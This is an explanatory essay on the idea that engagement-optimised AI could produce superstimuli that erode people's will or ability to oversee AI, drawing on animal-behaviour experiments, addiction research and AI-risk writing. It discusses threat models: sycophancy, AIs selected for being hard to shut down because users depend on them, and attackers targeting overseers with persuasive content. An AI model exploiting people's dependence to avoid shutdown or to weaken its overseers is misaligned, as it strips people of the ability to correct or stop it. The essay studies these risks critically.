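# AI Superstimuli and Human Oversight of AI

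## The claim and its parts

A superstimulus triggers a response more strongly than the natural stimulus for which that response evolved. Some researchers fear that AI systems trained to hold people's attention will produce superstimuli far more compelling than today's games, videos and social media. People absorbed in these experiences would lose the will or the ability to supervise AI.

The fear connects what makes media hard to stop using with how people keep control of AI, two subjects that researchers mostly study separately.

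### Feeds, chatbots and overseers

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders existing items for each user, such as the next video on TikTok or the posts at the top of a Facebook feed. The software keeps a record of what the user watched, clicked or skipped. A statistical model uses that record, and those of many other users, to predict how this user would react to each candidate item. The software shows the items with the best predicted reactions, adds the user's actual reaction to the record, and repeats the process.

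The company decides which reactions count. Suppose it ranks videos by expected minutes of viewing. A ten-minute video that the user is equally likely to finish or skip at once scores five. A two-minute video that the user will almost certainly finish scores just under two. The longer video goes first, whether or not the user would later be glad to have seen it.

Engagement is how much people use a product, as measured by watch time, clicks, replies, session length and return visits. Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a system to raise these measures. Some of this happens inside the ranking model, and some through A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to two random groups and keeps the version that people use more. Neither method requires anyone to know why a change raises engagement.

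A recommender can only pass on what somebody has already made, whereas a chatbot or video generator makes new content. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* predicts that, after algorithms that choose what people see, the next step is language models that write articles and podcasts tailored to keep each individual reader engaged.

To build a chatbot, developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Then people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers train a second model to predict those choices and adjust the chatbot so that this model scores its answers higher. They now also use other signals, such as whether a program the chatbot wrote runs, but human approval is still part of the training.

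Approval and engagement are different targets, since a user may approve of a short answer that ends the conversation. But both measure how people react, and people can react warmly to things that are bad for them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives the example of raters who mean to reward true answers but in practice reward the answers they believe to be true. This can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

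Overseeing AI means checking what AI systems do and being able to correct, restrict or stop them. The overseers include engineers who test a model before release, clerks who review automated decisions, inspectors, legislators and, indirectly, voters. Much of the work is dull. Participants in the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) described re-checking straightforward AI outputs as boring and tiring, and found ambiguous or extreme cases more engaging. These accounts describe how the work felt and don't show how many errors a bored checker misses, but they suggest why someone might worry about more entertaining things competing for overseers' attention.

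### Where the claim came from

The idea of a superstimulus comes from the study of animal behaviour, where Niko Tinbergen and others found birds that preferred exaggerated dummy eggs to their own. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applied it to markets in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007). A candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human taste evolved, so a taste that once guided people to healthy food no longer does. Yudkowsky thought video games could do something similar to other appetites, and opened with at least three people who had died after playing for days without rest.

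The argument relied mainly on competition. With illustrative figures, a company that made its game 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers, so companies would have an incentive to keep making games more addictive well past the point of harm. Customers could refuse, but their willpower evolved to resist weaker temptations. Regulators would be slow to act because their careers reward attention to spectacular failures, not to low-grade harm spread over many people.

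In the comments under the essay, two readers raised objections that bear on whether markets would correct the problem on their own. One noted that economists who model such situations keep concluding that people need only the means to control themselves, such as a workplace without candy machines, unless people underestimate their own weakness. The other had never bought *World of Warcraft* for fear of becoming addicted, and argued that a game can lose customers by being too addictive.

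*The age of superstimuli* (Ngo, 2018) describes superstimuli throughout an ordinary day, such as sugary cereal at breakfast, the most shocking news from the whole planet, notifications from A/B-tested websites, and a few hours of gaming at night. Richard Ngo, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, thought that social norms had weakened as a restraint, which left self-control and sometimes regulation. He expected new technology to make both easier to get around. Banning addictive substances had already been hard, and he expected a ban on addictive algorithms to be "nigh-impossible".

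Neither essay concerned the supervision of AI. The computer engineer Wei Dai came closer later in 2018 with the post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine learning systems that behave well on familiar inputs can fail badly on unfamiliar ones, and worse on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool them. Dai argued that human values probably have the same weakness. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what people most want could therefore end up searching for inputs on which their judgement fails, and offer them things that some part of human motivation cannot resist. Dai's examples included more powerful versions of video game and social media addiction.

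Critics replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can step back and reason about what tempts them. Dai accepted that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, but doubted that the check would hold against much stronger optimisation than other humans can apply.

In the short talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein described losing two hours at a stretch to Twitter, which only rearranges existing content. He said "I wouldn't stand a chance" against video, audio and text generated live for one particular person's brain, using a history of that person's online behaviour.

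He offered an experiment as a hint that such targeting might work. Volunteers saw two images, neither of them a cat, and had to pick the more cat-like one. The researchers had altered one image so that computer-vision programs took it for a cat, and the other so that the programs took it for a truck. People favoured the image that the programs took for a cat, by about 2 to 3% when the changes were hard to spot and by more when they were larger. A slight bias in a forced guess is far from a compulsion, but the result supports the narrower claim that optimising against a machine can turn up influences on human perception that nobody would have thought to look for.

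Meanwhile, other writers were asking what happens to people who no longer need to do things for themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the danger enfeeblement. He feared that people would lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", as *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) recounts. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) connected this loss to oversight, arguing that weaker decision-making in individuals and institutions would make people more likely to mismanage hazardous technology and to miss that an AI system's aims differ from their own. As a precaution, it proposed continually tracking attention span, literacy, working memory and similar measures so that a widespread decline would be noticed.

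Hendrycks argued that an AI built to be as helpful as possible could leave people unable to manage without it, like the coddled passengers in the film *WALL-E*. If an AI is built to be an ideal companion, he argued, people who rely on it for their social and emotional needs will tend to resist switching it off, even when it has become dangerous in some other way. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and two colleagues restated the market argument as one about selection. Platforms keep and refine the formats that hook users and drop the rest, which produces a "survival of the most addictive".

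Enfeeblement overlaps with the superstimulus claim but is not the same. A person can lose a skill without any compulsion, simply because a machine does the job well. The superstimulus claim adds that people may stop wanting to do the job. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* goes partway towards this claim, since it treats losing know-how as less serious than no longer finding and committing to what matters.

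Since 2025 the claim has also been part of a wider argument about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. On this view, economic power shapes culture and politics, and changes in culture alter how people vote and spend, so losses of influence in one area make losses in the others harder to reverse. The argument includes superstimuli far stronger than social media as one way culture could stop serving the people who live in it.

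Blair (2025) gives reasons in *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops* why generated video might reach that strength. AI can produce videos faster than anyone can watch them, so it can adjust to a viewer's reactions much sooner than a human creator could. It can also find patterns in the reactions of an audience too large and varied for any creator to understand. Blair saw the quality of the generators and viewers' willpower as holding the process back, but was not confident in either.

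Nearly all of this is reasoning from analogy, in essays, talks and conceptual papers. Technical AI research has paid the subject little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health. They identified only two articles on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and psychologists mostly publish elsewhere, so the count reflects one field's priorities rather than all the evidence. One reason they give for the lack of research is that a toxic sentence is visible in a single answer, while dependence may show only over many conversations.

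### Five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Stimuli outside the natural range can trigger human responses more strongly than natural ones.
2. Systems trained on engagement or approval tend to find or generate such stimuli.
3. Heavy exposure to them lowers people's motivation or ability for other demanding activities.
4. Oversight of AI depends on that motivation and ability in enough of the right people.
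5. Adaptation, markets and law correct the problem too slowly.

If all five premises hold, oversight weakens before anything restores it. The argument needs every one of them, so someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Even if the argument fails, oversight could be weak for other reasons. People may also neglect a machine because it usually works, or because nobody pays them to check it.

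A premise can also be true in a form too weak to support the next one. People may prefer candy to fruit without neglecting their work. Systems may raise engagement by being useful or by timing notifications better, without coming close to a superstimulus. The premise about heavy exposure is a causal claim, and whether it holds depends a good deal on what the exposure replaces. If an hour of generated video replaces an hour of television, public life may suffer no further loss.

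The phrase "enough of the right people" leaves open who those people are. Specialists do most of the direct checking of advanced AI, and they could remain alert while much of the public was absorbed in something else. Mass absorption would then matter mainly through politics, if voters stopped caring whether anyone did the checking. The last premise compares how fast the products change with how fast society responds, as families change their habits, rivals sell calmer products and legislatures pass laws.

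### How much control, and by whose design

The claim has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, some users supervise AI less well. For example, a man attached to a companion chatbot stops questioning its advice, or a tired reviewer turns to something more enjoyable on another screen and approves the last fifty outputs unread. In the strong version, society loses control of AI, meaning people can no longer correct or stop the systems that matter, even when they have good reason to.

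The strong version of the claim could come true without anyone abolishing human authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation may keep the legal right to stop a system, and physical access to it, yet have no workable alternative to letting it run. Its test is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice. Fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make reversal easier, so the outcome is avoidable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more pessimistic. Each decision to rely on AI may be sensible on its own, but together they could destroy the skills and social ties that people would need to stop relying on it. This loss could perhaps pass a threshold beyond which knowing the danger no longer helps, though nobody has shown where such a threshold lies.

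More evidence for the weak version therefore does not establish the strong one, because a regulator can remain competent even if a thousand users are distracted. The strong version requires lapses that affect people whose attention matters for oversight, last for a long time, and occur together, so that colleagues and institutions cannot make up for them.

Superstimuli may also arise by accident or by design. In the accidental case, a company seeks revenue and weakens oversight as a side effect, without intending to and perhaps without noticing. The company may deliberately make its product hard to leave, but the effect on oversight still counts as accidental because the company's target is the customer's time. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator of short-video users, built to help reduce addiction, and observes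 that the same mechanisms could serve a platform's growth by keeping users just short of burnout. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), companion apps that earn money from engagement have a reason to make the companion appear needy, because users then feel moved to look after it.

Here, a deliberate superstimulus is one that a person or an AI uses to weaken oversight. Dai's second neglected problem was one example, where people or AIs use persuasive systems to manipulate other people's values for their own benefit. He thought attackers had an advantage because they can easily measure whether a target has changed his mind, while defenders have to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

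Hendrycks described a case between accident and design. An AI that its operators come to need for their own wellbeing is harder to shut down, so it is more likely to survive and serve as the model for later systems. Selection could then favour AIs that people need in this way, even if no person or machine planned it.

Companies seek the largest paying audience, so accidental superstimuli would affect the general public, and overseers only as members of it. A deliberate attacker could study a few inspectors or engineers individually and target only them. This would require far less reach than a mass product, but the attacker would need a motive and access to those people. Correcting the problem would also be different, because the attacker could look for a way around each new safeguard.

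## Superstimuli in animals and people

Most of the evidence that an artificial stimulus can provoke a stronger response than a natural one comes from birds and fish. Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues began experimenting with artificial stimuli in the Netherlands in the 1930s. They mainly wanted to know which parts of a sight or sound an animal reacts to, and came across superstimuli while testing this.

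### Sticklebacks, eggs and beaks

In spring a male three-spined stickleback develops a red belly, claims a territory and attacks other males that enter it. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes placing models in more than 20 such territories. The males attacked crude shapes with red undersides much more intensely than models that looked much like a fish but had the silvery colour of a female. A red back provoked them less than a red belly. In courtship, males preferred a rough dummy with the swollen belly of an egg-carrying female to a dead stickleback with a normal belly. Even a male that had never seen another stickleback reacted to these cues.

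Robins gave a similar result. A male defending its territory would attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

In these tests, a crude model with the crucial cue drew a stronger response than an accurate model without it. That doesn't by itself show that the crude model was a superstimulus, which has to draw a stronger response than the live animal does. Tinbergen told experimenters to compare their best model with the live animal too, because a weaker response to the model meant that it still lacked something.

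Herring gulls would sit on blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally readily, as long as the eggs were the right shape. Red eggs were an exception. A gull would start to sit down, peck at the red egg, and start to sit again. If it settled, it calmed down, because it now felt the egg and no longer saw the colour.

Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends made about two hundred dummy eggs and used them to replace real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls left flat eggs where they lay and did not much like square ones. But if the egg was big and had rounded corners, a gull would do all it could to get it back into the nest. Colour and spots made little difference, according to the same source. However, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009), citing both Tinbergen and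 Baerends's group, lists herring gulls among the birds that respond unusually strongly to particular egg colours as well as sizes. Baerends's group studied herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974 (*L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*).

Newly hatched herring gulls peck at a red spot on the parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In the best-known experiment, Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads with patches of various colours and counted the pecks. Textbooks report that the chicks preferred red.

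In the original data, however, the chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tinbergen revisited*. Tinbergen had presented the red model more often than the others. He came to believe that the chicks had lost interest in it, and adjusted the figures. He disclosed the adjustment at first but left it out of his 1951 and 1953 books, according to the blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*. *Taking science on faith* (2009) counts ten publications in which his description of the results gradually shifted.

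Tinbergen left the old data sheets and cardboard heads in Leiden when he moved to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, recalls that some of ten Cate's students suggested repeating the experiment, which they did with replicas. When they showed the red model more often than the others, the chicks' interest in it fell sharply and red did not rank first. When they showed all the models equally often, red ranked first and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, although his later books presented corrected figures as if they were raw data.

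That dispute was about the colour of a patch. The superstimulus came from another experiment, which Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck published in 1950. They found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands near its tip than at a model of a gull's head. They did not test the difference statistically.

Ross-Smith did so with a closely related species on the Welsh island of Flat Holm. In one test of 31 chicks, the rod drew 21.7 pecks in 30 seconds and a cardboard head drew 17.1. In another, with 22 chicks, the figures were 20.9 and 10.4. A third test gave 22.0 and 20.1, too close to count as a difference. So the rod drew anywhere from about as many pecks as the head to twice as many. The head was a flat picture on a stick, so these tests don't show whether a chick would choose the rod over its living parent.

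Ross-Smith also added the features of the rod to the cardboard head one at a time. White stripes added about 6.7 pecks and a red bill about 3.5, while lengthening or thinning the bill added less than one each. These gains total about 11 pecks, close to the 10.5 by which the complete rod beat the plain head. Tinbergen had described separate cues adding up in the same way in other species.

### Why exaggeration can work

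Natural selection can only shape responses to things that animals encounter. Suppose a gull's eggs are 6 to 8 centimetres long, and the larger ones more often produce healthy chicks. A gull that is more attracted to larger eggs will then leave more offspring. A nervous system can produce this preference simply by making attraction increase with size. The same rule would make a 12-centimetre egg even more attractive, and selection has not corrected this because gulls never lay eggs that large. The preference would only show if someone gave a gull an artificial egg of that size.

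Responses vary with a cue even within its natural range. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that ordinary differences in the size of the parent's spot strongly affect how much chicks beg. A superstimulus extends such a trend beyond the natural range.

The trend does not always continue. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked 13.3 times at a rod 1 millimetre thick, about 18.6 times at rods of 3 and 4.5 millimetres, and 15.7 times at one of 12 millimetres. Likewise, a chatbot that encourages a personal bond might become more appealing as its warmth increases, then put people off if it becomes too warm.

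A preference may also carry over from another part of an animal's life. In several species of fish, females prefer red mates whether or not males of their species are naturally red, probably because red also marks nutritious food. Something similar may explain why chicks prefer the striped rod, which is thin, reddish and ringed, rather like a worm. In a 1981 study, chicks called out to model heads but stayed fairly quiet when pecking at rods, as if the heads were parents and the rods were food. Ross-Smith found some support for this explanation, but could not rule out that the preference is a pure accident of the chicks' nervous system. Tinbergen and Perdeck had thought that the rod resembled the parent's bill seen from below, but Ross-Smith's model of that view attracted no more pecks than the side view.

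Learning can produce a similar effect, called peak shift. Suppose that a pigeon gets food for pecking at a 5-centimetre circle and nothing for pecking at a 4-centimetre one. On the classic explanation, which the psychologist Kenneth Spence published in 1937, it learns two things at once. The reward creates a tendency to peck that is strongest at 5 centimetres and spreads to similar sizes. The lack of reward creates a weaker tendency to hold back, strongest at 4 centimetres, which spreads in the same way. What the pigeon does depends on the difference between the two. With invented numbers:

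| Size of circle (cm) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to peck | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Tendency to hold back | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The pigeon pecks most at the 6-centimetre circle, which it has never seen before. The memory of the unrewarded circle still reduces its pecking considerably at 5 centimetres, but has little effect at 6. Larger circles look less and less like the rewarded one, so the pigeon pecks at them less.

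Researchers have usually treated superstimuli as a matter of instinct and peak shift as a matter of training. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed experiments of both kinds, on animals from insects to birds, and found that the patterns hardly depend on the type of animal. They also saw no difference in principle between the two effects. If they are right, someone could create a superstimulus for a learned taste as well as an inborn one.

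Unlike the pigeon, people who learn to sort simple stimuli into two categories become more accurate all the way to the most extreme examples in most experiments (Livesey and McLaren, 2009). They probably work out a rule, such as "the greener ones go on the left", and the greenest example fits it best. Here reasoning removes the peak seen in the pigeon without pulling people back towards the middle. But these tasks measure how well people sort colours, and someone can sort a garish green perfectly without wanting to look at it.

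### What counts as a superstimulus

Let $R(x)$ be the strength of a response to a stimulus $x$, measured in the same individual in the same state. A stimulus $s$ is a superstimulus for that response if $R(s) > R(n)$ for every natural stimulus $n$ for which the response evolved.

The individual's state matters because a strongly motivated animal will respond to almost anything. Tinbergen mentions a hand-reared corncrake that tried to mate with its keeper's hand. The bird's isolation and the breeding season explain this better than any feature of the hand.

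The definition also ties a superstimulus to one particular response. Tinbergen stressed that such a cue never governs all of an animal's behaviour. A strong response is not necessarily pleasant, because an animal or person can be driven to seek something without enjoying it.

The wiki of the online forum LessWrong uses a narrower definition, under which a superstimulus must also be bad for survival, reproduction or a person's other important goals. Many people use the word this way, but this definition makes the argument about oversight harder to check, because showing that something is a superstimulus requires first showing that it is harmful. Leaving harm out of the definition makes it possible to check separately whether something is a superstimulus and whether it is harmful.

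Several other things attract people strongly and are easy to confuse with superstimuli.

A better product appeals to people because it does its job better. A good raincoat, for example, sells because it keeps the rain out, not because it triggers an instinct. The line between better products and superstimuli can blur, though. A modern apple exaggerates an old cue by being sweeter than a wild one, but it is still nourishing.

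A novelty attracts attention because it is unfamiliar. To distinguish a novelty from a superstimulus, an experimenter can offer something equally unfamiliar but within the natural range. If a strange egg of normal size attracts a gull as strongly as a giant one, the gull is responding to strangeness rather than size.

Drugs such as alcohol change the brain chemically, whereas a superstimulus works through the senses. A sweet drink with caffeine does both.

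Deception relies on a false belief, but a superstimulus can work without one. A fake warning from an email provider stops working once the recipient knows that it is fake, whereas a candy bar still tastes delicious to someone who has read the whole wrapper. The distinction is harder to draw in animals. A cuckoo chick's begging calls sound like a whole brood of reed warblers, which both misleads the foster parents and exaggerates the cue that makes them fetch food.

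Sweets are the usual human example, and mostly a good one. People respond to sweetness from birth, and sweets contain far more sugar than wild fruit. But honey is about four-fifths sugar, and humans have eaten it for as long as they have existed. A candy bar's sweetness is less unnatural than its combination of sugar, fat and salt, and how easy it is to get.

Whether pornography is a superstimulus depends on which response one measures. A picture on a screen has no touch, smell or affection, and may well arouse people less at a given moment than a willing partner does. But pornography could exceed anything natural in stimulating the urge to keep looking for someone new, since no one in the past could see hundreds of naked strangers in an evening.

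Cute toys have the big eyes and round heads that make people feel tender towards babies. A doll's eyes can be larger than any baby's, and the doll might draw more smiles than a baby does, but few adults would get up at night to feed it. The doll could therefore be a superstimulus for smiling but not for care, and only caring for it would compete with looking after a real child.

Novels are a weaker example of a superstimulus. They offer more secrets, crises and private thoughts than most people hear from their neighbours in a year, so they may exaggerate whatever feeds our curiosity about other people. But it takes years of schooling to enjoy one, and it is hard to say which natural stimulus to compare them with. If the comparison is with good gossip, people may well find the gossip more compelling.

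A good friend, however delightful, is not a superstimulus, because the human response to friendship evolved for friends. A strong attachment is therefore not by itself evidence of a superstimulus. To show that an artificial friend is a superstimulus, a researcher would have to compare it with good human friends, because nearly anything can look attractive compared with loneliness.

### From birds to people

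The psychologist Deirdre Barrett applied Tinbergen's idea to people in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). She argued that human instincts for food, sex and defending territory evolved for a very different world, and that modern imitations now trigger them too easily. Her examples include junk food, pornography, cute characters and television, which she saw as a substitute for company. She returns several times to the image of a bird that sits on a bright plaster egg and neglects its own, and in the last chapter she urges readers to get off the plaster egg.

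*I Am a Fake Loop* (Hendlin, 2018) builds on Barrett to describe advertising as a form of mimicry. Some harmless insects came to look like wasps, without intending to, because predators ate the ones that looked less like wasps. Hendlin thinks advertising develops in much the same way, through selection for profit. Advertisers may know which tricks sell, but they need not understand which instincts they exploit or the consequences, and they are fooled by the same signs as everyone else. The products excite a need without satisfying it, so people keep buying.

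This account explains how superstimuli could appear without anyone intending them, for instance through A/B tests. But it is an interpretation, since Hendlin does not measure whether advertisements trigger stronger responses than the things they imitate, and many advertisements have no effect.

One objection to this approach is that evolutionary explanations of human behavior are hard to test. Researchers can hatch gulls in an incubator and show them any model they like, yet after some sixty years they still had not settled why the striped rod works. No one can raise children who have never seen a face or tasted sugar. It is also easy to invent an ancestral purpose for almost any modern habit.

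The best reply is that researchers can measure a response without knowing its history. If people eat more of a snack as its maker adds fat and sugar beyond the levels found in any natural food, that result holds whatever the reason. This method works well for food, where the natural range is fairly clear, but badly for interests such as gossip or drama, where it isn't.

Costa and Corazza (2006) compared 776 artistic portraits with photographs of people of matching age and sex, and found larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips in the art. The measurements are good, but they show only that artists exaggerate features people find attractive, not that viewers respond more strongly to the portraits than to a beautiful face in person.

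Critics also point out that people get bored and can think about what they are doing. Animals get bored too. Ten Cate's chicks lost interest in the red patch when they saw too much of it, so a fixed superstimulus may wear out. A stream of new videos, unlike a plaster egg, can keep changing to hold interest, but variety does not prevent boredom entirely. People get tired of whole genres as well as single films, and Ross-Smith's chicks pecked less as a session went on, even though each model was different. Ross-Smith suspected that they were tiring of the test itself.

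Hendlin replies that people reflect less than they think, and that habits run most of daily life, as they must, because nobody could deliberate over every small action. This is plausible, but Hendlin also relies on psychological research from the 1990s which held that people's surroundings trigger most of their everyday behaviour without their noticing. Some of the best-known experiments in that tradition later failed to replicate. People can also stop acting from habit. For example, someone who habitually eats biscuits at their desk can decide in the shop not to buy any, before a packet is open.

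A further objection is that culture changes what attracts people. Fashions in food, music and bodies vary so much that a fixed list of human triggers seems impossible to write. Animal research gives this objection some support. Tinbergen describes a male cichlid fish, reared alone, that courted a silvery ball. Males that had grown up among their own kind courted only live females and ignored every model of a female, however accurate. Yet both kinds of male still attacked crude models of a rival, so experience had changed the courtship response but not the response to rivals.

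Peak shift offers another reply, since it works on learned tastes. If a culture teaches people to value fast guitar playing over slow, they may respond even more strongly to someone who plays faster than any guitarist they grew up with. Culture would then determine which features are worth exaggerating, and the effect would remain. This makes human superstimuli more likely, but makes specific ones harder to predict. It also stretches the definition of a superstimulus, because a learned taste has no natural stimulus in the original sense, only the examples people learned it from.

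A reviewer in the Wall Street Journal complained that Barrett did not weigh the harms of these stimuli against their often large benefits. I think this is a fair objection to treating superstimuli as a disease, though not to the claim that they exist. Sweet food is one of the pleasures of life, and so are novels, if they count as superstimuli.

### Images optimised against a brain

Tinbergen built his dummies by guesswork, trying one feature after another. Computers can search far more widely, and neuroscientists have used them to find pictures that excite single cells in a monkey's brain.

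In *Evolving Super Stimuli for Real Neurons Using Deep Generative Networks* (2019), Ponce and colleagues evolved pictures that made a monkey's neuron fire more than natural images did. The neuron was in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps the animal recognise objects. A program turned lists of numbers into pictures, and the researchers showed the monkey a batch of them while an electrode recorded how fast the neuron fired. An algorithm then kept the lists behind the most effective pictures, mixed them and added small random changes to produce the next batch. After many rounds, some of the pictures looked a little like animals or familiar people, and others like nothing in particular. The researchers didn't need to know beforehand what the neuron responded to.

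In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo studied V4, an earlier stage of visual processing, in monkeys. They fitted an artificial neural network to recordings from the monkeys' brains so that it could predict how strongly a site in V4 would respond to a given picture. Then they adjusted pictures until the network predicted very high firing, and showed them to the monkeys. The sites often responded beyond their natural range. The researchers could also raise firing at one site while holding it down at neighbouring sites, though imperfectly.

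Optimisation can therefore build something very like a superstimulus for a single neuron. Higher firing in a visual neuron means that the picture contains a lot of whatever that neuron detects, but not that the monkey likes the picture, wants to see it again or would give up a drink of juice for it. Those reactions and choices depend on many other cells, on what else is on offer and on how thirsty the monkey is. The method also needs a fast, clean signal from inside the skull. A company that wants to hold people's attention has only clicks and viewing times, which are much noisier but do measure behaviour.

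Veerabadran and colleagues' 2023 experiment with the cat-like images tested people's choices directly. A digital image stores the brightness of each colour in each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and in the subtlest versions the researchers changed no value by more than 2 (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*). That is enough to make a computer-vision program confidently call a vase a cat. People still saw a vase, and usually felt that they were guessing when they had to pick the more cat-like picture. Their guesses still leaned the same way as the machine's, and further experiments ruled out several mundane explanations for this.

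The 2 to 3% bias from subtle changes means that people would pick the favored answer about 52 or 53 times in 100 instead of 50. Among a million people with no preference, that would shift 20,000 to 30,000 choices, which would be a useful gain in an A/B test. The bias hardly matters for any one person, and it was measured on a question where people had no reason to prefer either answer. The researchers tuned the images against machines. Tuning them against human reactions might produce a larger bias, but the size of the increase can't be determined from this experiment.

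A stimulus would control someone's behaviour, in the sense that matters for oversight, if they kept watching it for hours on most days even when they had a good reason to stop. The monkeys and the volunteers had no good reason to stop looking at the pictures.

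## Addiction, habit and strong preference

People who have a good reason to stop watching, playing or chatting may carry on anyway. They may prefer the activity to anything else they could do, or they may continue out of habit, almost without noticing. They may have a self-control problem, meaning they do it more than they would choose to on reflection. Or they may have a behavioural addiction, a persistent loss of control over the activity despite serious harm.

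The third premise, that heavy exposure leaves people less willing or able to do other demanding things, means something different in each case. Someone with a strong preference can still do other work, and will if it pays or matters enough. A habit distracts a person for short periods until they notice it. People with a self-control problem may welcome restrictions on the product, because they already wish they used it less. Only addiction implies that someone may go on neglecting important work even when they badly want to do it.

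### Telling them apart

Three questions separate most cases.

1. Thinking it over calmly, does the person want to spend this much time on the activity? If so, they have a strong preference.
2. If not, does the behaviour stop once the person notices it or meets a small obstacle, such as having to type a password? If so, it is mostly a habit.
3. If it continues, has the person failed to control it for many months, at serious cost to their health, work or relationships? If so, it is probably an addiction. Otherwise it is a self-control problem.

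The categories overlap because an unwanted habit is a mild self-control problem and an addiction is usually a severe one. People may also answer the first question dishonestly or change their answer after a bad week.

A chess enthusiast might play 25 hours a week and turn down a promotion to keep her evenings free. If she would make the same choice again, she has a strong preference, even though her colleagues may find it odd.

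For two years, a slot-machine player has gone to the casino after work and stayed until his wages were gone. He has borrowed from his sister, and has promised to stop but gone back within days. He is addicted, unlike a man who plays the same machine every Friday and loses the $20 he planned to spend.

A woman who scrolls on her phone every night means to stop after ten minutes but puts it down at one in the morning. If charging the phone in the kitchen solves the problem, the scrolling was mostly habit. If she gets up to fetch the phone, she has a self-control problem, but probably not an addiction unless the lost sleep is seriously harming her.

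A person who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day may or may not be addicted. They may be housebound and glad of the company. They may wish they spent two of those hours with friends. Or they may have lost a job over it and deleted the app five times. According to *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?*, some researchers stress that the amount of use is never enough to establish an addiction.

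### Wanting and liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) defend the theory, which they first published in 1993, that addiction is mainly a disorder of wanting. On their account, the brain has partly separate systems for wanting, the drive to seek something, and liking, the pleasure it gives. Their explanation differs from the natural assumption that addicts take a drug because they enjoy it so much.

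The idea that wanting differs from liking came from experiments on rats. When a rat tastes something sweet, it licks its lips, much as a baby does. Researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of the rats' brains thought to produce pleasure. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. They apparently still liked sugar but no longer wanted it.

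In some people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to anything associated with the drug, and this can last for years after they quit. They want the drug more, but like it the same amount or less. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who became addicted wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high and steady. People can also want a drug without being aware of it. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless, yet pressed the cocaine button more often.

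Robinson and Berridge don't think habit explains addiction. People carry out habits automatically when they are distracted, whereas addicts have to find money and a dealer every day, which takes planning and ingenuity. They also don't think an addict's urges are irresistible. An addict may resist many times and still relapse, because one failure is enough. In a hypothetical example, someone who faces ten urges a day and has a 99% chance of resisting each one has only a 37% chance of getting through ten days without relapsing.

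The theory was about drugs, and its extension to games or pornography rests partly on brain scans. The brains of compulsive gamblers, for example, react unusually strongly to gambling cues, but scans of people who already have a problem can't show what caused it. Better causal evidence comes from Parkinson's disease. Up to 45% of patients who take certain drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or sex. A stimulus can therefore become much harder to resist because the person has changed, even if the stimulus has not.

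If wanting and liking can separate, a product could be a superstimulus for one and not the other. Neither users' reported enjoyment nor the time they spend on the product would then be enough to assess its effect on them. A trial of relationship-seeking AI, described in a later section, measured both wanting and liking.

### Unpredictable rewards

The timing of rewards also affects how long people and animals persist. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a pigeon gets food after, say, every 20th peck. On a variable-ratio schedule, it gets food after an average of 20 pecks, but the number varies unpredictably. B. F. Skinner and other behavioural psychologists found that animals on a fixed schedule tend to pause after each reward, while animals on a variable one respond quickly and steadily. Animals on a variable schedule also tend to continue for longer after the rewards stop.

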